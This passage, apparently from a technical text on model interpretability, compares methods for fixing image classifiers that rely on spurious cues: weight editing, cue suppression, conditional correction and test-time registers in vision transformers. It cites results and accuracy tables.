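Weight editing needs much less data. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) change one layer so that it responds to one concept as it already responds to another. Suppose a layer computes a road signal as 1 × asphalt + 0 × snow, and the classifier fails to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. Changing the second weight to 1 makes snow produce the same signal as asphalt. Images without snow are unaffected, but a ski slope now also produces a road signal.

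In a real layer, a concept is a pattern across many inputs. The experimenters take a photograph with a road and make a copy in which snow covers the road. The layer's input at the snowy positions is the key $k^*$, and its output at the same positions in the original photograph is the value $v^*$. They then look for new weights $W'$ that turn the key into the value:

$$\min_\Lambda\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert v^*_{ij}-f(k^*_{ij};W')\rVert\quad\text{with}\quad W'=W+\Lambda(C^{-1}d)^{T}$$

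Here $S$ is the set of edited positions, $f$ is the layer, $d$ is the main direction of the snow keys, and $C$ summarises the layer's inputs from other images. For an input $k$, the change in $W'k$ is $\Lambda$ times the number $d^TC^{-1}k$. $C^{-1}$ keeps this number small for common inputs, so the edit mainly affects inputs that resemble snow.

For the snow test, Santurkar and colleagues edited a VGG16 classifier using one photograph of a police van. They tested it on about 130 real photographs of other things on snowy roads, such as fire engines and school buses. The edit reduced errors on several of these classes, but fine-tuning on the same example didn't help.

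Santurkar and colleagues checked for side effects on the 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three images. This is reassuring overall, but if all three showed skis, the loss would be noticeable in a class with only 50 test images. They warn against such an edit when some classes depend on snow.

In the second test, a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it made a CLIP model classify household objects as iPods. Santurkar and colleagues edited the model to treat the word as a blank area, which corrected every such error on their six test objects. The edit worked even when it was made using a picture of a can opener with typed text, although the test objects carried handwritten notes. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected many of the errors, but it either lowered accuracy on real iPods or taught the model to associate the word with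 the object in the example picture.

This test was small, covering only six objects and one word. By comparison, Hernandez and colleagues had to handle ten class names when they removed text neurons, and they recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues ran a larger test on automatically altered images, such as vehicles with wooden wheels. With three examples from one class, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it corrected.

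Each edit takes little more than a minute, but someone has to choose the layer and the settings. In the larger test, the experimenters used 30% of the altered images to make these choices, so the process required more data than the three examples. For the snow and iPod tests, they reused settings that had worked well in the larger test.

### Correcting only the images that contain the cue

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, developed two ways of dealing with a known spurious cue. The first adds the cue to training images of every class and continues training, so the cue no longer predicts the label. The second avoids most of the training and suppresses the cue inside the network whenever it classifies an image. If $a$ is a layer's activity, $v$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the cue, and $z$ is the average activity on images without the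 cue, the corrected activity is

$$h(a)=a-vv^{T}(a-z)$$

Mean ablation of a direction sets the activity along $v$ to its average over images without the cue and leaves activity orthogonal to $v$ unchanged.

Suppressing the cue in every image harms classes that need the same information. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that uses hurdles to recognise horses. Hurdles have stripes, so suppressing the hurdle cue may also suppress the stripes that distinguish zebras from horses.

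The same thing can happen within one set of medical images. In a skin classifier, pale skin and white spots strongly activated the direction for light reflections. Suppose clean images average 1 along this direction and a photograph of pale skin with no reflection has a value of 4. The correction reduces that value to 1, so the classifier loses information about the skin.

Bareeva and colleagues therefore run the network once without any correction. They then suppress the cue and repeat the later part of the computation only if the network predicts a class linked to the cue or a detector finds the cue. The table shows accuracy on skin images from ISIC2019. In half of the tests, they added a reflection to every image.

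| Network | Test images | No correction | Correct every image | Correct linked classes | Correct if cue detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| ResNet18 | Reflection added | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% |
| VGG16 | Clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG16 | Reflection added | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% |
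| EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection added | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% |

Correcting every image lowered EfficientNet's F1 score on clean images from 82.0 to 8.5. This score combines precision and recall and is averaged over the eight diagnoses. A classifier that always gave the most common diagnosis would also score 8.5.

Conditional correction avoided most of this damage, but partly because it left some images uncorrected that needed correcting. Every image in the second kind of test contained a reflection, so a perfect detector would give the same result as correcting every image. For VGG16, accuracy was only 27.6% with the detector, compared with 56.8% when every image was corrected, so the detector must have missed many reflections. A correction that is seldom applied will always look harmless on clean images, so accuracy on images with the cue is the more important test.

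The method can work very well with a better detector. In a set of computer-generated bird images, the presence of a green box lowered a ResNet18's accuracy to 12.1%. Correcting only the images in which a detector found the box raised this to 97.0% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point. Correcting every image lowered clean accuracy from 98.8% to 40.1%.

### Moving activity instead of deleting it

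Some units that cause a visible defect also do necessary work. Vision transformers represent each small square of an image as a list of numbers called a token. In many of these models, a few tokens grow far larger in magnitude than the rest, usually in uniform areas such as a plain background. The token that summarises the image gives them much of its attention, so maps of that attention show bright spots on empty background.

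*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) proposed training models with extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the picture. This removed the outliers from the patches, but it requires retraining the model from scratch.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, obtained a similar result without training. They located the outlier patches in many images and selected the neurons in the preceding layers that were most active on those patches on average. Ten neurons were enough in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an openly available version of CLIP. They then added an empty token to the input. For each of the ten neurons, they copied its highest activity to the new token and set the neuron's activity to zero everywhere else. The outliers moved to the new token, while the same intervention on random neurons had little effect.

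Zeroing the neurons without copying their activity lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. Copying their activity to an extra token kept accuracy at 71.3%. Both edits silence the same neurons in every image patch, so the difference comes from keeping their activity in the extra token. That activity helps the model store information about the whole image. In another model, DINOv2, a simple classifier given only an outlier token recognised 84.5% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 73.3% for a token from the centre of the picture.

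Cleaner attention maps helped some tasks more than others. When Jiang and colleagues used OpenCLIP's cleaner maps to outline objects, the overlap with the true outlines rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. On a test of finding objects without labels, OpenCLIP improved by only 0.1 points, while DINOv2 improved from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers.

Outliers also erase the local content of their patch, and Jiang and colleagues used this against misleading text. They found the text in each picture with a text detector and moved the outliers onto it. The share of pictures in which the text fooled CLIP fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Unlike Santurkar and colleagues' edit, this doesn't depend on the particular word. But painting over the text reduced the share to 7.6%, so intervening inside the network adds little once a detector has found the text.

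Jiang and colleagues' search starts from large tokens, so it could miss the neurons responsible for some bright spots in attention maps. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found patches in the large version of DINOv2 that attracted strong attention even though their tokens weren't unusually large in the final layer.

### Choosing a repair

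Last-layer retraining is the natural first choice for a classifier with a known spurious cue if someone can label enough images from every group, including the rare ones. A quick test is to remove or cover the cue in some images. If the classifier then recognises the object, it already has the features it needs. If it doesn't, the earlier layers need further training, because neither retraining the last layer nor removing units will add the missing features.

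Weight editing works better when such images are hard to collect but an example is easy to make, as with snow on a road. The edit applies wherever the first concept appears, so the two concepts should mean the same thing for every class. Conditional correction is safer when a cue misleads the classifier about one class but is essential for another, as long as a detector finds the cue reliably and the extra computation for each image is acceptable.

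Moving a unit's activity elsewhere makes sense when zeroing the unit removes the defect but damages the model's other abilities, and when there is somewhere harmless to put the activity. So far the evidence comes from vision transformers, where an extra token can hold the activity.

Removal is still a good option when there are too few labels for retraining and the cue is well separated from useful information, whether in neurons or in features. If there is enough clean data to fine-tune after pruning, it makes sense to fine-tune the intact network first, since that may repair the failure without any pruning.
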